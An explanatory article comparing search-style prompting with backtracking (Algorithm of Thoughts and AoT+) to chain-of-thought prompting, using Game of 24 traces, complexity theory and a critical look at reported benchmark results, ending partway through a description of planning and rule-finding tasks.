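# Search-style prompting with backtracking compared with chain-of-thought prompting

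## What the three kinds of prompt show the model

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. Prompting means steering the output by choosing that earlier text, without changing the model. For reasoning tasks, users often put a few worked examples, called exemplars, before the problem they want solved, and the model continues in the same manner. In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, each exemplar goes from problem to answer in one direct series of steps. In search-style prompting, the exemplars show attempts at several routes, including dead ends and backtracking.

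*Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known search-style method, Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT). *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025), by three members of the same group, describes AoT+, whose exemplars also include the current state of the problem at intervals. Both papers report large gains over CoT prompting, but they tested models from before developers trained most leading systems to reason at length unprompted, so the figures may not apply to later models. It is harder to say what models in general learn from an exemplar that contains a search.

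Researchers have not fully settled what a model takes from a demonstration in its prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the term "in-context learning" to describe a model picking up a task from such demonstrations while its weights stay fixed. A prompt with several demonstrations is "few-shot", and one with none is "zero-shot". They deliberately left open whether the model learns something new from the demonstrations or recognises a pattern it met in training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still lists several rival interpretations, including Bayesian inference and a hidden form of gradient descent.

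*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones. Across 12 models, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The format of the demonstrations, the range of possible labels and the kind of input text mattered much more. Those tasks had short answers, so the result does not carry over directly to long worked solutions, but it does mean a model may not learn what the writer of an exemplar intended. It could learn a search procedure from a written-out search, or only that a long list of sums should come before the answer.

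### One puzzle in three styles

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) built each exemplar from an input, a chain of thought and an output. Ordinary few-shot exemplars leave out the chain of thought. One test question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After an exemplar that gave only its answer, the model answered 27. After an exemplar that showed its working in a few short sentences, the model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

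The apple problem needs no search, since each step follows from the last, but the Game of 24 does. A player receives four numbers and must reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. Sel and colleagues put the number of distinct expressions for a set of four numbers at nearly 13,000. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested models on 100 puzzles from the harder part of a list of 1,362, and the AoT experiments reused those puzzles. A dataset card on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, gives a human solve rate of 80 to 90% at that level, in roughly 10 to 15 seconds.

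Take the puzzle 8 6 4 4, which appears in both AoT papers. A CoT exemplar for it needs only a few lines:

```
Problem: 8 6 4 4
8 − 6 = 2
2 + 4 = 6
6 × 4 = 24
Answer: (8 − 6 + 4) × 4 = 24
```

This text doesn't explain why 8 − 6 was a good opening. Whoever wrote the exemplar already knew the solution, but a model that imitates it has to pick a good opening at the first attempt. In an example from the AoT+ paper, Sel and colleagues gave GPT-4 exemplars of this kind and then the puzzle 11 10 5 1. The model wrote three correct steps that led to 5, then closed with ((11 − 10) × 1) × 5 − 1 = 24, ending in "= 24" as all the exemplars did. The left side equals 4 and uses the 1 twice.

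An AoT exemplar for the same puzzle includes the failed attempts. The shortened trace below follows the AoT pattern. Each indented line combines two of the three remaining numbers, then lists the sum, difference, product and quotient of the two that are left.

```
Problem: 8 6 4 4
Try 8 × 6 = 48. Numbers left: 48 4 4
   4 + 4 = 8.     Left: 48 8.    Results: 56, 40, 384, 6
   4 − 4 = 0.     Left: 48 0.    Results: 48, 48, 0, undefined
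   4 × 4 = 16.    Left: 48 16.   Results: 64, 32, 768, 3
   4 ÷ 4 = 1.     Left: 48 1.    Results: 49, 47, 48, 48
   48 + 4 = 52.   Left: 52 4.    Results: 56, 48, 208, 13
   48 − 4 = 44.   Left: 44 4.    Results: 48, 40, 176, 11
   48 × 4 = 192.  Left: 192 4.   Results: 196, 188, 768, 48
   48 ÷ 4 = 12.   Left: 12 4.    Results: 16, 8, 48, 3
No 24 here. Go back to 8 6 4 4.
Try 8 − 6 = 2. Numbers left: 4 4 2
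   4 + 4 = 8.     Left: 8 2.     Results: 10, 6, 16, 4
   4 × 4 = 16.    Left: 16 2.    Results: 18, 14, 32, 8
   4 + 2 = 6.     Left: 6 4.     Results: 10, 2, 24. Found.
Answer: (8 − 6 + 4) × 4 = 24
```

Each line of this trace can be described in standard search terms. A state is everything about the problem that matters for the next step. Here it is the numbers left, which are 8 6 4 4 at the start and 48 4 4 after the first multiplication. An action turns one state into another, in this game by replacing two numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient. The states that can be reached from the start form a search tree, with 8 6 4 4 as the root and actions as the branches. Every path ends in a single number after three actions. The AoT prompt advises against negative and fractional results, which leaves 14 different first actions from 8 6 4 4. More than one path can succeed, since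 (6 − 4) × (8 + 4) is also 24.

A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. The state 48 4 4 is a dead end, since the eight lines under it cover every pair of remaining numbers, and allowing negatives or fractions would not help. Backtracking means abandoning a path and resuming from an earlier state. The trace backtracks a short way each time it finishes an indented line and returns to 48 4 4 for the next, and further when it leaves 48 4 4 and returns to the root. A depth-first search (DFS) follows each path to its end before going back to the last untried choice. In the AoT prompts, however, the heading "Backtracking the solution" introduces a read-out of the successful path after the search is over, not a return from a dead end.

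For AoT+, the main visible change is a label on each state. Sel and colleagues print such labels for a different task, Blocksworld, in which a solver must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. Carried over to the Game of 24, the scheme would look like this:

```
Problem: 8 6 4 4
1.      8 × 6 = 48.   State: 48 4 4
1.1     4 + 4 = 8.    State: 48 8
1.1.1   48 − 8 = 40.  State: 40. Not 24.
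Back to 1. State: 48 4 4
1.2     48 ÷ 4 = 12.  State: 12 4
1.2.1   12 + 4 = 16.  State: 16. Not 24.
Back to the start. State: 8 6 4 4
2.      8 − 6 = 2.    State: 4 4 2
2.1     4 + 2 = 6.    State: 6 4
2.1.1   6 × 4 = 24.   State: 24. Goal reached.
Answer: (8 − 6 + 4) × 4 = 24
```

The label 1.2.1 marks the first candidate for the first operation, then the second candidate for the second, then the first candidate for the third. A later line can use the label to return to a state and copy it, so the model does not have to rebuild the state from the list of actions.

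The reason for this is easier to see in Blocksworld than in arithmetic. In the AoT+ paper's example, block A starts on B, B on C, and D on E. A model prompted with plain AoT, which lists actions but not the resulting positions, follows one path until E is on B. It then writes that it is returning to the initial state, moves A to the table, and tries to "Unstack E from B". But E was on B only in the abandoned path. In the initial state, E is on the table under D. Sel and colleagues call this a state hallucination and attribute it to the model having to keep recomputing the current position as the text grows. They compare the remedy to memoization, which means storing a computed result to avoid computing it again.

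The two methods are harder to tell apart in the Game of 24, because the AoT exemplars for that game already list the numbers left after every operation. So do the CoT exemplars in the AoT paper and the earlier ones that Yao and colleagues used. A chain of thought can therefore write out the state without backtracking, and a search can leave the state out, as the Blocksworld trace did. CoT and AoT+ prompts may differ in whether they write out the state, whether they search, or both, depending on the task and on how the experimenters wrote the baseline.

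### What goes into a search-style exemplar

Sel and colleagues break the design of AoT into four parts. The first is dividing the problem into steps, which CoT also requires. In the Game of 24, each step is one arithmetic operation, and a puzzle takes three steps.

AoT has the model write the candidates for each step one after another in a single text, whereas other methods draw each candidate separately. The argument for this rests on a small example in which the authors asked an older model for prime numbers. The model's second most likely choice for the first number, considered in isolation, was 1, which is not prime, but the list was correct when the model wrote it continuously. A model writing candidates in one text can take the earlier ones into account, whereas the second most likely token at a given point may not begin a sensible alternative.

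The exemplars must also convey which candidates deserve attention. AoT does this through the choice of steps shown, without a separate rating step. The researchers recorded the steps they took on each puzzle, drew at random from those records and put them into a uniform layout, expecting that a model shown promising routes would favour such routes itself. In the trace above, the search tries 8 × 6 and 8 − 6 as first actions and none of the other 12, but the exemplar records only the result of that human judgement and gives no reason for it.

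Finally, the exemplar must show where to resume after a failure. The main AoT prompts follow depth-first search and leave out unpromising branches. This order keeps a state's children close together in the text, which the authors hoped would lead the model to rely more on nearby text than on distant text. They also wrote a breadth-first variant, which lists several first actions, then several second actions for each, before finishing any path.

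These prompts contain more than their exemplars. The AoT prompt for the Game of 24 opens with instructions on which operations to avoid, shows how to check a final pair of numbers, and states that every puzzle has a solution. The number of exemplars is also uncertain, because Sel and colleagues describe a five-exemplar setting but print ten in their appendix. Crediting a gain to backtracking requires accounting for all of these factors.

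Writing such exemplars by hand is slow, and the results depend on the writer's habits. AoT+ instead uses exemplars assembled partly at random. Sel and colleagues start with one successful attempt at a problem and four unsuccessful ones. They take a random number of steps from the start of the solving process, then jump between states in the failed attempts, keeping a random number of steps after each jump. Every exemplar ends with the final steps of the successful attempt, so each one reaches the goal.

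On 8 6 4 4, one of the failed attempts might run 8 + 4 = 12, 12 + 6 = 18, 18 + 4 = 22. If the splice keeps only the first step, the exemplar reaches the state 12 6 4, then drops it and jumps elsewhere. A person with any feel for the game would have continued from 12 6 4, because (6 − 4) × 12 = 24. A random exemplar can thus abandon a good state as readily as a bad one, so it doesn't show which states are promising. It still shows that a solver may drop a path, resume from another state and reach the goal.

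According to Sel and colleagues, accuracy hardly changed when random traces replaced human ones. If so, the third part of the AoT design, the human sense of which moves look promising, contributes little through the exemplars. Either the model supplies its own sense of this, or that sense matters less than the AoT paper suggested. The finding is also consistent with what Min and colleagues saw in much simpler tasks, where the form of the exemplars mattered more than whether their content was correct. However, the Blocksworld exemplars printed in the AoT+ appendix only loosely match the recipe for random traces.

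### Search in the text, search by a program, and repeated sampling

In AoT and AoT+, the model carries out the whole search in one generated text, writing the candidates, the failures and the backtracking without other software. In Tree of Thoughts (ToT), the method of Yao and colleagues, an ordinary program holds the tree and calls the model for small jobs. For 8 6 4 4, the program calls the model once to propose possible next operations, then calls it again to judge whether each resulting set of numbers can still reach 24. The program keeps only the five best-rated states and repeats the process one level down, which makes this a breadth-first search.

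ToT and AoT have different weaknesses. A ToT program stores every state and gives the model only the one it needs, so the Blocksworld error described above, in which part of an abandoned path was carried into a new one, is very unlikely. But someone must write code to read the model's replies and manage the tree, and each puzzle takes many calls. AoT needs one call and no code, but it relies on the model to go back to the right place. With AoT, the model can also draw on its earlier failures because they stay in the text, though experiments are needed to show whether models do this.

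Self-consistency also makes several attempts at a question, but without a search tree. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. The model answers the same question m times with some randomness, giving final answers a₁, …, aₘ, and the method returns the most common one. The idea is that correct chains are more likely than mistaken ones to agree on an answer. The paper's main experiments used 40 samples per question.

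Self-consistency's vote works when correct answers can match, as the numerical answers to word problems do. In the Game of 24, every chain gives 24 as its result, so the vote has to be over expressions. Different correct expressions, such as (8 − 6 + 4) × 4 and (6 − 4) × (8 + 4), can then split the vote. A weak result for self-consistency on this game is therefore poor evidence about repeated sampling in general.

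Best-of-n drops the vote. The model produces n answers, and the problem counts as solved if a checker accepts any of them. If each sample on a given puzzle is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and n = 10, this comes to about 65%. When p varies from puzzle to puzzle, the average over many puzzles rises more slowly than the formula implies, and more sampling doesn't help on puzzles where p is zero. Best-of-n also needs a reliable checker, which is easy to get for arithmetic but not for many real tasks.

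Neither form of sampling backtracks. Each sample starts again from the original problem, even if an earlier one went wrong only at the last step, whereas a search can return to the middle and reuse earlier work. But repeated sampling is like search in one important way, since both allow more than one try. The AoT exemplar above computes 42 final numbers before it stops, while the CoT exemplar computes only one.

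### Three questions about the gain

Reports of a gain from search-style prompting can bear on three different questions, and the answers need not agree.

To test whether accuracy rises, it is enough to give the same model the same problems under each kind of prompt and count the correct answers. This comparison is fair for a user with an unlimited budget who wants the better prompt.

An AoT exemplar is much longer than a CoT exemplar, and so is the output that imitates it. A user might get several CoT answers for the price of one AoT answer. The relevant baseline for judging whether AoT improves accuracy is therefore CoT with self-consistency, or with best-of-n where a checker exists, at the same total number of tokens. AoT could beat a single CoT chain by a wide margin and still be less accurate than this baseline.

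Even if search-style prompts did better than CoT with equal compute, that would not show that search was the reason. The exemplars also differ in length, in how many candidate answers they test and sometimes in whether they write out the state, and the instructions around them may differ too. Wei and colleagues ran a control for a similar problem with CoT itself. They had models replace the reasoning with as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots did about as well as no chain of thought, so extra output alone did not explain the benefit in the models they tried. For search-style prompts, the random traces of AoT+ are a partial control of this kind, since they keep the returns to earlier states but remove the judgement behind them. A more telling test would use exemplars that keep the length, the candidate answers and the written states but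 never backtrack.

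## What theory says written-out search can add

### A three-step calculation

Suppose a puzzle takes three steps, and at each step a model has a 0.34 chance of making a move that keeps the solution reachable. A single chain must make such a move at every step, so it succeeds with probability 0.34³, or about 4%. In experiments by Sel and colleagues, GPT-4 with CoT exemplars also solved about 4% of Game of 24 puzzles, although its chances surely varied from step to step.

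If the model notices every dead end as soon as it enters one, it can go back a step and try again. With up to five tries per step, its chance of getting past each step is 1 − 0.66⁵, or 87%, and its chance of solving the puzzle is 67%, using at most 15 steps. Five separate chains also take 15 steps, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%, because each chain starts from the beginning and good early moves from one aren't reused in another. With no limit on tries, the backtracking model needs about 9 steps on average and separate chains need about 76. For n steps with a chance μ of choosing well at each, the averages are n/μ and n/μⁿ, so the gap grows exponentially with the length of the problem.

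It is optimistic to assume that a model detects every dead end immediately. The AoT exemplar for 8 6 4 4 takes eight lines to establish that 48 4 4 is a dead end. A model can skip those lines by evaluating a state without exploring it, but its evaluation will sometimes be wrong.

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analysed what such misjudgements do. In their simplified setting, the model checks each step and retries any step it rejects. Let e₊ be the chance that it accepts a step into a dead end, and e₋ the chance that it rejects a good step. If it cannot undo a step once accepted, each accepted step is good with probability

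μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

and the chance of solving the puzzle is this number to the power n. For three steps and μ = 0.34, the results are:

| Dead ends accepted (e₊) | Good steps rejected (e₋) | Chance of solving the puzzle | Average steps in a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 8.8 |
| 0% | 50% | 100% | 17.6 |
| 20% | 0% | 37% | 6.4 |
| 20% | 20% | 31% | 7.4 |
| 20% | 50% | 18% | 9.9 |
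| 50% | 50% | 4% | 6.0 |

In the last row, the model judges by coin toss and does no better than a single chain. Yu and colleagues proved that checking raises accuracy exactly when e₊ + e₋ is below 1, so even a weak judge helps if tries are unlimited.

Rejecting good steps looks harmless in the second row only because the model can keep retrying. With five tries per step, rejecting half of the good steps cuts the success rate from 67% to 22%, even if the model never accepts a dead end. If only one path works and the search never returns to an abandoned state, rejecting a fifth of the good steps caps success at 0.8³, or 51%. Yu and colleagues concluded that rejecting good steps is the worse error when the budget is limited. They also noted that a model that has just failed at a state may be more likely to fail there again, which makes the condition for benefiting from search stricter.

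A search can also undo a step that it accepted earlier. Yu and colleagues modelled this by having the search reject the previous step after a set number of failed attempts. On long problems, this beats retrying only if the model rejects steps more often from dead ends than from states that can still lead to a solution, and if it makes enough attempts before going back. They trained very small transformers on two tasks and found that undoing earlier steps helped with Sudoku, where a wrong board can visibly break a rule, but not with multiplication, where finding an error means redoing the sums. The Game of 24 is closer to Sudoku in this respect, because every path from a dead end finishes on a number other than 24.

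The benefit of search also depends on which steps the model marks as wrong. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, studied models that keep their failed attempts in the text and become less likely to repeat any step they have marked as wrong. If the model identifies the first wrong step reasonably often, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, n. But if it marks only steps in the second half until it has ruled all of those out, its chance of a correct first step stays the same for 2^(n/2) attempts. In that case, search has no lasting advantage over independent samples.

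Plain depth-first search is close to this bad case, since it abandons a bad opening only after trying every continuation. This takes little computation in a three-step game but an impractical amount in a thirty-step one, unless the model prunes well. Wolf and colleagues tested a small model on arithmetic with one planted error and found that it sometimes identified the error and sometimes a later step. This is only indirect evidence about dead ends, since a step like 8 × 6 = 48 is a poor choice but correct arithmetic. Their favourable result also assumes that the model never resumes from a path it has rejected, but they found that real reasoning models often go in loops.

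### The number of tokens as a limit

The calculations so far take the model's skill at each step as given. Other theoretical work studies what a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute at all. A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. It can do many operations in parallel within a layer, but the number of layers limits how many it can do one after another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that writing T intermediate steps raises this limit to T, because the model can build each step on the ones before it.

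Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, related the number of written tokens to ordinary computing time. Let TIME(t(n)) be the class of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps on an input of length n. Let CoT(t(n)) be the class that some transformer can solve after writing t(n) tokens. Leaving out logarithmic factors on the right, they proved that

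TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

The proof of the left-hand side uses a transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine. Each token records only what changed: the machine's new internal state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved along each tape. To work out the next step, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's position on each tape, then looks up the last symbol written there.

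Chain-of-thought tokens add little power if their number grows only logarithmically with the input length n. With a polynomial number of tokens, a model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) have since proved, in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, that increasing any reasonable allowance r(n) of at least n tokens to r(n)^(1+ε) makes new problems solvable, however small ε > 0 is. There is therefore no length beyond which more tokens stop helping.

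"Chain of thought" in these theorems means any intermediate text, including text that backtracks.

### The claim for Algorithm of Thoughts

Sel and colleagues used this theory to argue that AoT can solve a wider class of problems than CoT. Their corollary states that if a transformer prompted with AoT can write aⁿ intermediate tokens, then

TIME(aⁿ) ⊆ AoT(n)

where AoT(n) refers to AoT's decoding steps on an input of n tokens. They take this to mean that AoT can handle problems in NP, whereas CoT can handle those in P. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check once found, though not necessarily quick to find. Many puzzles and scheduling problems have this form.

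The proof in their appendix is two sentences long. A backtracking search may visit every branch of a tree. The number of branches grows exponentially with depth, so the search may write exponentially many tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's result then applies, with aⁿ in place of t(n).

Only the first of these steps mentions backtracking, as a reason for the text to be long. The second step works for any text of that length, so the same argument gives TIME(aⁿ) ⊆ CoT(aⁿ). AoT appears stronger because the notation is AoT(n), even though the model writes aⁿ tokens. If AoT(n) meant n tokens, the corollary would be false for any a above 1, because a transformer that writes n tokens can't solve more than a computer can in roughly n² steps. CoT stays within P only when it is limited to polynomially many tokens, and the same limit keeps AoT within P.

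The proof also has a gap. Merrill and Sabharwal stated their simulation result for machines that run for at most polynomial time, and aⁿ is exponential. The result plausibly extends to exponential time, but the numbers inside the network then need more digits as the problem grows. Real models have fixed precision and a limited context window.

Even a repaired corollary would show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal cautioned that their constructions don't imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well, and a prompt doesn't change the weights. The exemplars in a prompt could serve as the program for a transformer that simulates a universal machine, which runs whatever program is in its input. But nothing in the theory shows that GPT-4 is such a transformer, or that ten solved puzzles specify a search program.

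These theorems also concern how difficulty grows with the size of the input, but the Game of 24 always has four numbers, so a large enough network could memorise the whole list of puzzles the experiments drew from. The theory does support the weaker claim that a model has more room for serial work when the prompt leads it to write fifty lines rather than three short ones.

### Models that choose how long to reason

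Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsolvable*, extended the argument to models with a "thinking" mode, in which the model itself decides how much to write before answering. They call this internal scaling. They assume that a model writes at most polynomially many tokens with the mode off and may write exponentially many with it on. They also assume that it always stops eventually, and they adopt an idealised transformer much like Merrill and Sabharwal's. From this they derive four equalities:

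| Length counted | CoT | AoT |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | P | NP |
| Exponential | EXP | NEXP |

EXP and NEXP are the exponential-time counterparts of P and NP. Xia and colleagues assume, as most computer scientists do, that P differs from NP and that EXP differs from NEXP. Under these assumptions, each move to the right or down is a real gain.

The proof for NP uses the fact that every solvable instance has a short certificate, such as a filled-in Sudoku grid, that a computer can check quickly. A successful AoT path writes down a certificate and then checks it, both in polynomial length. Conversely, if an AoT model accepts an input, the text of its successful path can serve as a certificate, because a computer can run the transformer token by token and confirm that it would have written that text.

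However, Xia and colleagues measure length differently in the two columns. They count every token for CoT but only the tokens on the successful path for AoT, and their definition allows exponentially many more for the rest of the search. By this measure, the AoT solution to 8 6 4 4 is three operations long, however many failed attempts come before it. Xia and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that the full search may take exponentially many tokens for problems in NP and doubly exponentially many for problems in NEXP.

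If both columns counted every token, AoT would lose its advantage. Repeated CoT sampling would also reach NP under the more generous count, since a chain that guesses a certificate and checks it is short whenever it succeeds. The definition of internal scaling is also a problem, because a model with thinking off writes only polynomially many tokens in total, too few for the exhaustive search that the NP result needs. On these assumptions, AoT prompting without a thinking mode stays within P.

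Xia and colleagues also argue that redundant tokens don't enlarge the class of solvable problems, and that only the essential steps of a computation count. This fits Wei and colleagues' earlier finding that rows of dots did not work as a substitute for a chain of thought. But the theorem assumes the essential steps are present, and doesn't show that an AoT prompt produces more of them. The case for combining search-style prompts with thinking modes therefore rests on Xia and colleagues' experiments, where that combination generally did best.

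### Why restating the state should help

The theory makes a more specific case for the other ingredient of AoT+, writing out the current state. Let s₀ be the starting state, a₁, a₂, … the actions, and f the rule that gives the state after an action. If the text lists only actions, then to find the state after k of them the model has to work out

sₖ = f(… f(f(s₀, a₁), a₂) …, aₖ)

while producing the next token. If the text already contains the previous state, it needs only sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, aₖ). Over a plan of 20 actions, a model that recomputes the state from the start each time has to apply 210 actions in all, against 20 if it writes the state down after every action. Restating the state every five actions brings the total to 60.

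A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always compress written-out steps into one token. Merrill and Sabharwal considered finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states that read one symbol at a time. A transformer can simulate any finite automaton if it writes the state after each symbol. If it has to answer at once, no fixed number of layers is enough for every automaton, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same. A standard example of a hard case is tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps.

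Some tasks are easier than this, and Blocksworld may be one of them. A block's position depends only on the last action that moved it, so a model could look up that action without composing all the others. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulated Turing machine similarly writes only the changes and looks up the rest. In principle, then, a model does not always need to restate the full state.

Backtracking makes the lookup harder because the last action in the text may belong to an abandoned path, as in the Blocksworld error described earlier. Without a written state, the model has to work out which earlier actions still count, and this gets harder each time it backtracks. This suggests that search-style prompts need to restate the current state more than direct chains do.

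Sel and colleagues also give a simpler reason. Language models tend to use the beginning and end of a long text better than its middle, and restating the current state puts the needed facts near the end. However, a mistake in a written state carries over into every later state the model derives from it, so whether restatement reduces errors overall has to be measured. Because the argument does not depend on search, a long chain of thought that never backtracks should also benefit from written states.

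## Accuracy in direct comparisons

### The Game of 24

The largest gain from AoT came in the Game of 24, where GPT-4 solved 4% of puzzles with CoT exemplars and 71% with AoT exemplars. Sel and colleagues used the 100 hard puzzles that Yao and colleagues had chosen for Tree of Thoughts. With AoT, the model answered each puzzle once at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token. The CoT figure is an average over 100 answers per puzzle.

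The table below sets these results beside those of Yao and colleagues.

| Method (GPT-4, same 100 puzzles) | Yao and colleagues | Sel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| CoT | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency, 100 samples | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, up to 10 corrections | 27% | 27% |
| Direct answer, best of 100 | 33% | – |
| CoT, best of 100 | 49% | – |
| ToT, keeping 1 state per level | 45% | – |
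| ToT, keeping 5 states per level | 74% | 69% |
| AoT | – | 71% |
| AoT, final answers corrected by hand | – | 78% |

The first three rows of figures from Sel and colleagues match those from Yao and colleagues to the decimal, so they were probably taken from the earlier paper, although Sel and colleagues credit only the fourth row to it. If so, the CoT and AoT figures may come from different versions of GPT-4, since Yao and colleagues ran their tests in May 2023. A version change is unlikely to explain the gap, because other models showed it as well. Claude 3 solved 9% of the puzzles with self-consistency and 68% with AoT, and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did far better with AoT than with direct answers.

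Chance alone can move a score on 100 puzzles by several points. If a method would solve a share p of all puzzles of this difficulty, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

AoT's accuracy of 71% on 100 problems has a standard error of 4.5 points, so its true rate could plausibly be between 62% and 79%. The standard error of a difference between two methods is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. AoT and ToT differ by only 2 points, with a standard error of 6.5, so the difference could be due to chance. AoT's lead over CoT, 67 points with a standard error of 4.9, is far too large to be due to chance.

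AoT and ToT were about equally accurate on this game. A puzzle-by-puzzle comparison could be more sensitive, because both methods faced the same puzzles, but it would give little evidence that AoT was better. In the case most favourable to AoT, it solved the same 69 puzzles as ToT and two more. If two equally good methods differed on only two puzzles, one method would solve both half of the time. ToT's score also depended on its settings. Sel and colleagues stopped it after it had visited 100 states, while Yao and colleagues reported 74% for ToT, slightly above AoT's score.

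CoT's best-of-100 result is a much harder baseline than a single chain. If CoT had a 4% chance on every puzzle, 100 attempts would solve 98% of them. They solved 49%, so GPT-4 must have had a fair chance on some puzzles and almost none on many others. AoT solved 71 of the same 100 puzzles, including at least 22 of the 51 that CoT missed in all 100 attempts, without the answer checker that a best-of-100 score assumes. Bad openings probably explain many of CoT's repeated failures. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of CoT chains had already failed after the first operation, and a model that gives a bad opening high probability will repeat it in most of its samples.

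AoT failed on 29 puzzles. On 9 of them, GPT-4 reached its token limit before finding a solution. On 4 it found a solution but wrote the final expression incorrectly, and on 3 it found one but kept searching. The other 13 failures include arithmetic mistakes. Counting the 7 puzzles where GPT-4 found a solution as successes raises AoT's score to 78%. According to Sel and colleagues, ToT's score already included manual help of this kind, which would make 78% against 69% the fairer comparison, though that gap is still only about 1.5 standard errors.

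### Crosswords and creative writing

Mini crosswords have a 5 × 5 grid with five clues across and five down. Yao and colleagues used 20 of them as a test, and Sel and colleagues reused them. The score is the share of the 200 words that the model filled in correctly. AoT scored 52%, against 46.5% for ToT and 15.6% for a baseline labelled self-consistency. That label seems to be a mistake, since the baseline made only one call per puzzle and its score equals Yao and colleagues' figure for plain CoT.

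The ToT figure is a more serious problem. Sel and colleagues say they took it from the ToT paper, but Yao and colleagues report there that ToT got 60% of words right. If 60% is right, AoT was less accurate than ToT on this task. ToT also completed 4 of the 20 grids. For AoT, Sel and colleagues give only a breakdown of each puzzle's first error, in percentages that correspond to 3, 1, 5 and 10 out of 19, so GPT-4 probably made a mistake in 19 of the 20 grids. Most of these first errors were badly chosen words, and the next most common was misreading the pattern of letters already on the board.

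Words in one grid share letters, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and 200 words provide less information than 200 separate problems. Even if the ten words in each grid were always all right or all wrong, AoT's lead over CoT would still be 2.6 standard errors. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the exemplars may not account for all of it. AoT made two calls per puzzle. The first was a warm-up, which the CoT baseline lacked, in which GPT-4 suggested five words for every clue. The second call then started from a suggestion that fitted well with the others.

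Yao and colleagues also tested ToT on crosswords without backtracking. Its word score fell from 60% to 20%, close to the CoT level. When they instead removed pruning, the step that drops hopeless states, the score fell to 41.5%. Backtracking clearly helped on this task, at least when a program controlled it.

The gain in creative writing was much smaller. The model receives four random sentences and writes four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. GPT-4 rated coherence from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.93 for CoT, 7.56 for ToT and 7.58 for AoT. Some of the ToT paper's authors also compared 100 pairs of CoT and ToT texts blind. They preferred ToT's text in 41 pairs and CoT's in 21, and found the other 38 similar. Exploring several plans seems to have helped a little, but the difference of 0.02 between AoT and ToT is negligible.

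### Tasks that need little search

Sel and colleagues also tested two textbook programming problems. Coin Change, in its usual form, asks for the fewest coins that make up a given amount. Edit Distance asks for the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into another. AoT solved 96% of the Coin Change problems, compared with 76% for CoT, and 90% of the Edit Distance problems, compared with 64% for CoT.

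These gains are large, but they probably have little to do with search. Depth-first search is a poor method for both problems because the number of paths grows too quickly. The standard method is tabulation, which solves the smallest cases first and builds the larger ones from them. For example, with coins of 1, 3 and 4, the fewest coins needed for the amounts 1 to 6 are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Each entry is one more than the smallest of the entries 1, 3 and 4 places before it, with 0 coins for the amount 0. Sel and colleagues left ToT out of this test because it cannot use tabulation, which implies that their AoT exemplars did.

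Filling in a table never leads to a dead end, so an exemplar that demonstrates it goes directly from problem to answer, as a CoT exemplar does. GPT-4 did better when the prompt demonstrated a good algorithm, but this result is not evidence that showing failed attempts helps.

AoT and CoT scored almost the same on ordinary question answering. Sel and colleagues tested them on the first 100 questions each of GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts).

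| Method (GPT-4) | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 51% | 73% |
| CoT | 86% | 82% |
| ToT | 90% | 83% |
| AoT | 89% | 84% |

The differences between AoT and CoT are 3 points and 2 points, with standard errors of about 5 points. The AoT prompt for these questions had no exemplars and instructed the model to propose three strategies, work them out in detail and choose the best. The test is therefore only loosely relevant to prompts with written-out searches.

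### Planning and rule-finding with AoT+

For AoT+, Sel and colleagues chose two planning tasks and two tasks in which the model has to infer a rule from examples.

The two planning tasks are Blocksworld and Logistics. In Blocksworld, the model stacks blocks and may lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In Logistics, it delivers packages using trucks within each city and planes between airports. The first Logistics exemplar has six packages in three cities, and its plan takes 28 actions. For both tasks, the model writes its final plan in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, so a program can check whether every action is legal and the plan reaches the goal.

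In List Functions, the model sees pairs of lists and must find the rule that turns the first list of each pair into the second. For example, the pairs [5, 2, 9] → [2, 9] and [7, 1] → [1] fit the rule "drop the first number". In ACRE (Abstract Causal REasoning), a machine switches on when certain objects are present. If a brown cylinder alone leaves the machine off, but the cylinder and a blue sphere together switch it on, the sphere must be the cause. For each new group of objects, the model must answer "on", "off" or "undetermined".

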